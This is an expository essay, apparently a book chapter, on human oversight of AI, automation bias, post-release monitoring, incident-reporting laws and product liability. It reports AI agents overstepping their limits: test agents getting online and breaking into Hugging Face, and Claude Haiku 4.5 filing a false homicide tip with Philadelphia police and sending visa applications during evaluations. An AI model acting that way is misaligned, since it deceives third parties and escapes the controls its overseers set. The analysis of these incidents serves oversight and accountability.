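The average obscures a difference among cases in which the doctor was right and the tool was wrong. Doctors who thought that none of the citations supported the tool's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so the experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. The result is still awkward for Article 14, because a provider that wanted to help people interpret its product would probably add citations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy that biased recommendations caused among clinicians.

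People sometimes make the same mistake as an AI for reasons other than automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it, a difference that could be due to chance. The company that makes the tool is among the authors' affiliations. Hard cases mislead both people and software, so a hospital that multiplies the nurse's error rate by the assistant's will underestimate how many heart attacks they both miss.

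Overall accuracy can also stay the same while people become less careful. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an online experiment with 290 people that compared a design that recommends an answer with one that helps people test hypotheses. Participants did equally well with both, but those who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A hospital that looked only at total accuracy would miss this change, which matters if the errors that become more common are the dangerous ones.

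### Recruiters and lenders who receive biased advice

Bias is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis because it appears in a pattern of decisions, each of which may look reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. The researchers matched the competing candidates' work histories for quality and, in some rounds, added AI recommendations that favoured one racial group. Without AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time.

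Participants' previous hiring experience made no difference to whether they followed the AI's biased recommendations. The University of Washington (2025) suggests that people may have recognised the most severe bias, since they followed it around 90% of the time rather than nearly always, but that recognising it was not enough to cancel its effect. Because the competing candidates were about equally good, following the AI never meant choosing an obviously worse one.

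European Commission researchers found a different weakness in professionals, a failure to distinguish good AI advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany hiring and lending decisions to make, with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. The staff were equally likely to follow either one. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind the project, even describes the participants as largely ignoring the AI's advice, which would mean they weren't relying on it too much. A warning about automation bias would not have helped them tell good advice from bad.

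The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that an AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the staff's own prejudices. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employee who expects trouble for rejecting a profitable recommendation has a reason to accept it even if she sees the bias, and more time or better software would not change that.

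The newer evidence supports much of Green's critique and extends it to trained professionals using current tools. But the doctors in two of these experiments were more accurate with AI than without it, which complicates his conclusion. A hospital that removed the software to avoid automation bias could make more wrong diagnoses.

### Three hundred proposals a day

Even a careful overseer can miss errors if she has too much to review. Suppose a bank's AI system proposes decisions on loan applications, and a reviewer has to approve or reject 300 proposals in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, she will see six errors a day. If she catches half of them, she will miss three a day, or 750 in a year of 250 working days.

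Assuming that the reviewer catches half of the errors is not pessimistic, since very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The calculation also assumes that she never rejects a correct proposal. If she wrongly overrides 1% of the 294 correct ones, she adds about three errors, and the bank ends the day with six, as many as it would have had without her.

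A more accurate system makes her job harder in one respect. If the error rate is 0.2% instead of 2%, fewer applicants are harmed, but she sees an error only once in 500 proposals, or less than once a day. People are bad at watching for rare events. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin's article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest, gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, but the pilots were used to it working and did not check the engine instruments for several minutes.

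The bank could instead have the reviewer spend more time on the proposals the system marks as uncertain. Suppose it marks 30 and she spends eight minutes on each. That takes four hours and leaves 53 seconds for each of the other 270. If five of the six errors are among the 30 and she catches four of them, only two errors pass, even if she misses the one among the other 270. But this works only if the system marks the proposals that are likely to be wrong, because errors in unmarked proposals would get less scrutiny than before.

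### When imperfect oversight helps

Catching three errors a day still matters to the three applicants affected. It is often fair to compare a reviewer with having no reviewer, and one who catches half the errors and rarely overturns a correct decision is an improvement. When the dermatologists were right and the tool was wrong, they still kept their own answer in about 65% of cases.

Product design can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy record and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true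 effect could plausibly be between about 1 and 14 points. A provider could build such a signal into its product under Article 14. The signal would miss errors that all the models share, and a green light next to a wrong answer might make a doctor trust that answer more.

The benefit disappears if the vendor uses the overseer as an excuse to release a worse product. Suppose the loan system's vendor knows that a person will check every proposal, and so releases a version that is wrong 4% of the time instead of 2%. The reviewer now faces 12 errors a day and catches six. The other six pass, as many as would pass with the better version and no reviewer, and the bank also has to pay her salary. This is the false sense of security that Green worries about, and it is a good reason to decide how accurate the system must be before relying on anyone to correct it.

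### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

A person overseeing an automated system may be blamed for its failures even if they can't oversee it effectively. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it.

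The usual example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators found that a television programme was streaming on her phone and that she repeatedly looked down.

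The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never correctly predicted her path, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Some months before the crash, it had cut the people in each test car from two to one.

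Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide that year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

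The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez could brake, and the Safety Board thought she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, for failing to supervise its drivers, and for lacking adequate ways to prevent the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Htin goes further and treats her inattention as a predictable result of passive monitoring. That seems right as an explanation of why attention lapses, but it does not excuse watching television at the wheel. Only Vasquez was convicted, although Uber controlled almost everything that made her failure likely and fatal.

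The difference arises partly because the criminal court had to decide whether one person had broken the law, while the Safety Board could consider every cause. Other courts can divide responsibility, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver who was using its Autopilot. Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles go further and give the person in the driving seat immunity for how the car drives itself.

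The triage nurse has a better excuse than Vasquez because she was looking at the screen and the hospital had allowed her ninety seconds. But the hospital's log will show her name next to the level she accepted, without the staffing plan. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use predictive software in child-welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

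### Agents that act faster than people can approve

A person can accept or reject what a triage assistant or a loan system proposes, but AI agents carry out long tasks in many small steps and often don't stop for approval. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rearrange appointments, and it makes one change every two seconds. In the 96 seconds that the loan reviewer has for a single proposal, the agent makes 48 changes. If an employee had to approve each one, the agent would save the hospital little or no time. If she only checks the totals in the evening, she may find out too late that the agent has cancelled a cancer patient's scan.

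Professional duties have not changed to account for AI agents. In *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, Hron (2026) points out that a lawyer is still accountable for work an agent does on her behalf, even if she can't see some of its steps. He calls for lasting logs, tool use that can be inspected, and sources that stay attached to each claim. Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to lawyers and so has an interest in the subject, but an investigator would need the same records. These records help to explain a cancelled scan afterwards, though they don't prevent it.

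In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. The responsible person writes down the rules, values and limits that apply to the agent, and when it must stop and ask. The agent then works without needing approval for each step. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the limits for the next run. For the appointments agent, the hospital might allow changes to routine check-ups, forbid any change to cancer care, and require a person's approval before the agent moves more than 20 appointments in one clinic.

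Managers have long delegated work to employees in this way, but an employee learns much from colleagues and can tell his manager whether he understands why a rule matters. Baum and colleagues doubt that such conversations work reliably with an agent. The hospital would therefore have to write down things no receptionist needs to be told, such as that a patient waiting for a biopsy result should not get an automated message about it at midnight.

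Baum and colleagues also use the scheme to identify who is responsible. If the agent cancels the scan, the hospital may have forgotten to forbid it, or engineers may have translated the rule badly into the agent's instructions. The agent may have broken a clear rule, or nobody may have read the logs that showed it doing so the week before. Each failure points to a different party. Whoever set the agent's limits must still explain the result, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This partly answers Matthias's responsibility gap, since somebody chose the conditions that made the cancellation possible, even though nobody could have predicted that particular cancellation.

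Limits fixed in advance are useful only if they hold. In 2026, OpenAI meant to keep its test agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face. Telling an agent in writing not to change cancer care appointments is therefore weaker than giving it an account without permission to change them. Someone also has to respond when the agent reaches a limit. Baum and colleagues accept this and present their scheme as an addition to live intervention, not a replacement. If a hospital sends its staff 200 approval requests a day, they will be in the same position as the loan reviewer.

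### A proposal to divide the duties in negligence law

Htin's article proposes that the division between creator and deployer should matter in court. It starts from a formula that American judges use for negligence, under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If going without a second night nurse creates a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and a hospital that could have hired the nurse for $60,000 was careless. Htin argues that the formula fails when the precaution is a person checking something that people cannot check, such as a tumour pattern that only the software can detect, because no amount of effort by the doctor would be enough.

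Htin would replace this vague burden with specific duties. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned a person to oversee an AI system without designing the work around human abilities. In high-stakes work, it might have to require overseers to record their own view before seeing the AI's output, use systems that flag uncertain outputs, and train staff on how the product fails as well as how it works. The developer would have to prove that people can oversee its product. If the product caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Htin reasons that a developer can build in these features once for less than it would cost every customer to make up for their absence.

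This would protect the nurse better than the present arrangement, because her lawyer could cite the ninety seconds as the hospital's breach and the missing warning about jaw pain as the firm's. The reliance on standards is the weaker part, because NIST's framework describes a process for managing risk but does not set a required level of accuracy. A firm could follow every step and still sell an assistant that no nurse can check in the time she has.

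Some of the precautions also need better evidence. The dermatologists recorded their own answers before they saw the tool's, as Htin recommends, and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. A court that treated recording answers first as proof of reasonable care would excuse a deployer whose overseers still missed most of the errors that mattered.

Htin would also make developers and deployers share a duty to monitor products after release. Deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database. One hospital may see the assistant miss an unusual heart attack only a few times a year, and blame a tired nurse each time. With reports from fifty hospitals, the firm could see that the nurses were all missing the same kind of patient.

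## Updates, monitoring and incident reports after release

No review before release can find every fault in an AI product. Some faults are so rare that they show up only when many people use the product. The conditions of use also change, and the creator and suppliers keep updating the product. The creator's duties therefore continue after release. In EU law, post-market monitoring is the duty to keep collecting evidence about a released product and to act on it.

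### Faults that testing before release misses

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program came from Epic, a maker of hospital-records software, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it. Across about 38,000 hospital stays, it performed considerably worse than Epic's own figures had indicated. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

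A program can also get worse without anyone changing it. The same hospital had switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues later described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Covid-19 had filled the wards with feverish patients who did not have bacterial sepsis, so the link between fever and sepsis that the program had learned from earlier patients no longer held.

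### From the first sign to a repair

For the triage assistant, the most useful evidence is a list of patients who were given a low urgency level but turned out to have had a heart attack. Only the hospital can compile this list, by matching triage records with later diagnoses, and only the medical-software firm can compare lists from many hospitals. The AI Act reflects this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written monitoring plan and to analyse performance data, including data from deployers, throughout the system's life. These duties will take practical effect when the Act's high-risk rules apply, from December 2027.

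Pooling the lists also helps the firm find faults sooner. In the earlier example, the assistant misses 5% of the 400 unusual heart attacks that the firm's customers see each year, or 20. Suppose an update doubles the miss rate to 10%. A hospital with a tenth of the patients would go from two misses a year to four, but it would see four or more by chance about one year in seven without the update. All the customers together would go from five misses to ten in three months, and chance alone would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. So the firm could notice within three months a fault that one hospital might not establish in a year. In those three months, the update would have caused five more patients to get the wrong triage level.

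Someone then has to decide who must act, because the cause could be the firm's update, a new version of the underlying model, a faulty blood-pressure monitor or a cut in nursing staff. The hospital should not wait for that decision, since the Act requires deployers to suspend use of a system that presents a risk. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers.

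The quickest repair is usually to go back to the previous version, but this works only if the firm has kept that version and its supplier still runs the old model. The firm also has to tell hospitals which patients the fault affected and when, so that the hospitals can call them back. It should then record what it found and add the missed cases to its test set, because otherwise the next update may bring back the same fault.

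### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device, even a repair, normally requires a new application to the FDA. This gives makers a reason not to improve a mediocre model. In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let a maker describe future changes and their tests in its original application and then make those changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects.

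The triage firm would begin by listing specific changes. It might propose to retrain the assistant once a year on records from new hospitals, without changing its inputs, its five urgency levels or the adult population it serves. It would also state whether every hospital gets the same update or each gets its own version. A promise to "improve the model" would be too vague for the FDA to know what it was approving.

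The firm then sets out a protocol for making each change, explaining where the new records will come from, how it will retrain the model, and which records it will reserve for testing and never use in training. It also sets the pass marks. Suppose it reserves records of 400 heart attacks with unusual symptoms and allows an updated version to miss no more than 12. A version that passes has detected at least 97% of them, so the firm can be about 95% confident that the version's true detection rate is above 95%. The firm could also require that detection not get worse for women or for patients over 75.

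In the impact assessment, the firm weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A more sensitive assistant would catch more heart attacks but also move more healthy people up the queue, so other patients would wait longer.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. A year later the firm retrains the assistant and runs the tests. If the new version misses 11 of the 400 heart attacks and meets the other pass marks, the firm may release it, update the instructions and file the results. If it misses 13, the plan does not permit the release. Extending the assistant to children would be outside the plan, however well the tests went. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

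Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in its original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. The main strength of both arrangements is that the firm commits to a pass mark before it has worked on an update for a year and promised it to customers. The weakness is that the regulator approves a method and usually does not see the results before the update reaches patients. The reserved records also become outdated. If a new drug changes how heart attacks present, the assistant could keep passing a test that no longer reflects the patients in the emergency department.

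### General-purpose models that change underneath a product

A change control plan assumes that the maker of the device decides when the device changes. If the triage firm accesses its underlying model through a cloud service, the model's developer makes some of those decisions.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The share of its answers to programming problems that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The code was not necessarily worse, and a person could easily have deleted the marks. But a product that passed the code straight to a computer would have stopped working, even though the product's maker had changed nothing. ChatGPT's users likewise received OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update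 without choosing it.

Business customers can usually avoid sudden changes by choosing a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the creator retires it. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but FDA clearance typically takes several months. If moving to the next model required a new application, the triage firm could be left without a product it may lawfully sell. It could try to include the replacement in its change control plan, but it would have to specify tests for a model that does not exist yet, and the FDA might well find that too vague. The firm could instead negotiate longer notice, or run an open-weight model on its own servers. That model would change only when the firm changed it, but the firm would have to fix any faults itself.

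### Liability for updates and missing updates

Under the EU's older product liability rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when the product went on the market. This defence is less suited to software, which can change after sale, than to products that stay the same. The new Product Liability Directive removes it for defects caused by a software update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates directly or through another company.

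If the triage firm installs an update that makes the assistant worse at recognising heart attacks, it cannot defend itself by pointing out that the original version was sound. If the firm learns about the assistant's weakness with jaw pain and could correct it but does nothing, it may be liable for failing to supply an update. But if it supplies the correction and the hospital doesn't install it for a year, the directive's preamble treats the hospital's failure as outside the firm's control. The firm's liability is less clear when the model's creator makes a change. A manufacturer is also in control of a third party's update if it authorised or consented to it, so a firm that lets its cloud supplier switch models automatically has probably accepted the risk.

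The directive does not itself require anyone to provide updates. A firm may therefore stop supporting a product but could remain liable for it.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Lawmakers have also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to an authority. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

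| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to the national authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | With the high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 |
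| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, to California's emergency-services office | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
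| RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to a new state office in New York | Nearly the same as SB 53 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's deadlines are less strict than they look, although Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls them aggressive. The governor's memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, starts the 72 hours for reporting an incident when the developer has determined that one occurred. A company that takes three weeks to decide whether an event qualifies might still report on time.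 California's 15 days run from discovery, which leaves less room for argument, but neither state's deadline starts before somebody notices a problem.

The triage assistant is probably a medical device, so the firm would report any injury from the missed heart attack under EU device law, which has similar deadlines to the AI Act. It would report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act itself. In the United States, a device maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA. A hospital has ten working days to notify the maker, and it must also report deaths to the FDA.

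### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, from the Philadelphia Police Department, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in and submitted the form as if it were a witness, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page gave no description of the killer.

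Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). The department's system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

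Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out, however, that Anthropic had stopped the test on the day it found the tip. It therefore already knew enough to act, and nine days is hard to justify for a phone call about a murder case. Still, an immediate call would only have cut the total delay from 81 days to 72.

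The larger failure was in detection. Anthropic had the transcript from the first night, and the police had the tip in their files, but nobody read either one. Anthropic had begun searching old transcripts in July for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Novaknown reports that Anthropic left lower-risk tests, such as the one with random web pages, until last.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three break-ins. The search missed a batch of tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found them in August only because it was collecting transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other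 case as serious. Such a search can find old break-ins but comes too late to prevent them. An automatic alert whenever a test model submitted a form to a real website could have exposed a false tip the night it was sent.

Like the police, the State Department heard late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unintended action, some of them on government websites. The company judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and says it notified each agency involved. One of its test models had also sent 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department heard about them on 8 October and had processed none. Anthropic has since turned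 off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. If it had done so on 30 July, when it disclosed the first three break-ins, its models could not have sent the August applications from those tests.

None of the laws in the table would have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Nobody died or was injured, the model deceived the police rather than its developer, and the test did not involve a high-risk system on the EU market. If the deadlines had applied, Anthropic would have met California's, which would have ended on 13 October, 15 days after discovery. New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 1 October if Anthropic determined on the day it found the tip that an incident had occurred. If it determined this only at the end of the technical review, it would have met New York's deadline too.

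The day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must notify affected parties and fix such incidents. Aydogan, citing Axios, reports that the task force called this a national-security obligation but specified no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week later the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of the leaders is to build a reporting system for early warnings of breaches and hacks, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. For now, a company that finds another false tip has been told to report it but has no published deadline for doing so.

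### When the vendor closes or the model disappears

Monitoring after release depends on the provider staying in business. Babylon Health, a British company whose app offered AI symptom checks, collapsed in August 2023. Another company, eMed, bought much of its British business, while its American operations closed. Under EU law, a buyer that keeps selling a high-risk system under its own name becomes its provider and takes over the monitoring. If there is no buyer, a deployer that cannot reach the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. EU countries must also ensure that a bankrupt provider's technical file stays available to the authorities. Officials could then find out how the triage assistant worked, but nobody would have a duty to repair it.

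A company can retire a model even when its business is doing well. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This could help an investigator rerun the case of the woman with the aching jaw years later, provided that the firm has kept the exact inputs and settings. It doesn't help a hospital that needs the model tomorrow, because preserving a model doesn't keep it available to customers.

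A hospital that cannot see inside the assistant can still check whether the assistant's behaviour has changed. It could keep 200 old cases with known outcomes, including 40 heart attacks with unusual symptoms, run them through the assistant every month, and investigate whenever the urgency levels shift. This would catch a large change even if the vendor had not announced it, but it would not explain the change. The purchase contract can also give the hospital copies of the logs, notice of every model change, and access to the code if the vendor goes out of business, although the code is of little use to a hospital with nobody able to maintain it.

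If nobody can test and repair the triage assistant, the hospital should switch it off, even if it still seems to work. Switching it off is also risky, because nurses who have relied on it for years may be out of practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused part of the fall. A hospital would still be wise to have its nurses practise without the assistant before retiring it.

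## How an injured person can hold the creator liable

The woman whose heart attack the triage assistant missed can sue the companies that made the assistant. She can sue in negligence, by showing that a company was careless, or in product liability, by showing that the product was defective. AI makes both routes harder because the company holds most of the evidence. AI also usually causes harm through a person's decision, such as the nurse's, so the company can blame that person.

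### Negligence and the price of a safeguard

In an American negligence suit, the woman would have to prove that the medical-software firm owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. The duty is fairly easy to establish, because a firm that sells triage software can foresee that its errors will hurt patients, and her medical records show the loss. Most of the dispute would be about breach and causation.

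American judges decide whether a company was careless using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. It compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) times the loss (L). This assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk, which few AI safeguards do. The more exact version compares the burden of a safeguard with the expected harm it prevents. If the safeguard lowers the probability from P₁ to P₂, omitting it is negligent when B < (P₁ − P₂) × L.

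Suppose a safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. It would reduce the expected harm from $10 million a year to $5 million, which is a saving of more than its cost, so omitting it is negligent. A second safeguard at the same price might cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, preventing only $2.5 million of expected harm a year. The company may leave that one out without being negligent, even though the remaining expected harm of $5 million a year is larger than the safeguard's cost.

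The result depends on probabilities that are often guesses. In the first calculation, the safeguard is worth its price only if it lowers the yearly chance of harm by more than 0.6 percentage points. The injured person's expert might testify that it lowers the chance by 1 point, and the company's expert that it lowers it by 0.5. No records exist to settle that disagreement when the harm is a rare disaster. The company's own test results may provide the probabilities for frequent errors, such as missed heart attacks, so a claimant's lawyer would ask for those results early.

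A claimant must usually also show that the firm's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, which can be hard. Suppose the assistant misses 20 unusual heart attacks a year, and a test that the firm carelessly skipped would have led to a version that misses 12. The test would have saved eight patients, but each of the 20 has only a 40% chance of having been one of them, so all 20 could lose their claims. If the better version would have missed only eight, each patient's chance would be 60% and all 20 could win, including the eight whose heart attacks it would also have missed.

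With software, an expert can sometimes avoid this problem by running the woman's data through a corrected version to see which urgency level it proposes. This requires the original inputs and a corrected version that someone has built. She would still need to show that the nurse would have acted on the right level and that earlier treatment would have helped.

### Design defects, safer alternatives and warnings

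In a product-liability suit, the court examines the product more than the company's conduct. Some defects arise in manufacturing, when one unit differs from its design, but copies of a program are normally identical. Suits over AI therefore mostly allege a defective design or a failure to warn.

American courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. A design fails the consumer-expectations test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and it fails the risk-utility test if its risks outweigh its benefits. In many states, the claimant must also identify a safer alternative, a practical change that would have reduced the risk without ruining the product. California allows either test, and if the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

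For the triage assistant, a simple alternative design would be a lower threshold for flagging a possible heart attack. If the lower threshold cut missed heart attacks from 20 to eight a year and moved 1,000 healthy patients up the queue, a jury could reasonably find the original design defective. If it moved up 30,000 of the 100,000 patients, the urgency levels would do little to help staff decide whom to see first, and the firm could easily defend the original.

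A safer alternative design is harder to specify when the complaint is about how a general-purpose model talks. An engineer cannot point to a faulty line of code, and a claimant who says only that the company should have trained the model better has not described a design. Claimants' lawyers therefore focus on features around the model, such as its memory, age checks and rules for ending a conversation.

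The safer-alternative test makes product liability similar to negligence, because a jury that weighs the cost of changing the product against the harm the change would prevent is roughly applying the Hand formula. But the claimant doesn't have to show who in the company was careless.

A company must also warn of risks it knew about or could have discovered. In American cases about medical devices, the warning usually has to reach the professional rather than the patient, so the firm might meet this duty by telling the hospital about the assistant's weakness with jaw pain. Courts generally do not accept a warning as a substitute for a practical, safer design.

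### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These tests developed around physical goods, and companies have long argued that software is not a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court noted that other courts treat aeronautical charts as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

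The first major test of liability for chatbots came from Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that the company designed the app to manipulate users like her son, with a program that presented itself as a real person and even a lover.

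The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* sets out their argument. They said courts had repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. They also argued that users have a right to receive speech, and that a court order changing the characters would infringe it.

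Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims on 21 May 2025. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". MTSU, a Tennessee university that follows free-speech cases, reports that she was "not prepared" to decide the question at that stage. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Google remained a defendant because it allegedly helped develop the technology. Law360 quotes her ruling that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

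The distinction between design and expression is sensible but hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly part of the design. A character's declaration of love is expression, but it also results from design if the company trained the model to produce such sentences because they keep people talking.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises the First Amendment analysis in Conway's ruling as cursory. The ruling decided less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury weighed the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

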